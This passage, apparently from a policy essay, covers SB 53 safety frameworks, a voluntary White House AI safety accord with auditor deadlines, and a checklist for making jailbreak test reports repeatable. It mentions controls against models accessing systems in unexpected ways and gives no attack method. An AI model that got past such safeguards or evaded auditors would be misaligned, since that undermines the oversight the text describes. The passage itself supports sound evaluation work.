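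California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, for example, how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that commits in its framework to repeating jailbreak tests every three months is legally required to do so, but if the framework is vague, there is less to enforce.

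The White House accord is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business, signed it in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

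Outside auditors could in principle check much of what public reports leave out. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or food supply chains. Accountants check the books against settled rules, but the auditors that the White House says AI labs will hire are due a month before the labs' own minimum standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that these auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

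None of the dated commitments mentions jailbreak tests or a public report. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That concerns what a model does on its own initiative more than what a user can persuade it to do, though an auditor could still examine both. It would be a useful early sign if Google, Meta and SpaceX opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks, which all three excluded from their disclosure programmes in August.

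### What a report needs so that others can repeat the test

Another team can repeat a jailbreak test, or at least judge how far to trust it, if the report contains the following:

- The product, exact model version, access route, type of account, settings and test dates.
- The safeguards in use, and which of them stopped each attempt if the testers could see this.
- The number of harmful requests, how the testers chose them, and the results without a jailbreak.
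- Every class of attack tried, including those that failed.
- The attempts per request, hours, computing costs, and the testers' skill and inside knowledge.
- The judge, its instructions and thresholds, and its error rates against human labels.
- The share of harmless requests refused on the same dates.
- Counts as well as percentages, with a measure of uncertainty.
- The dates of the report to the developer and of the fix, with results for the original jailbreak, its variants and a fresh search afterwards.
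- The name of an independent body that holds the unpublished prompts and answers and can run the test again.
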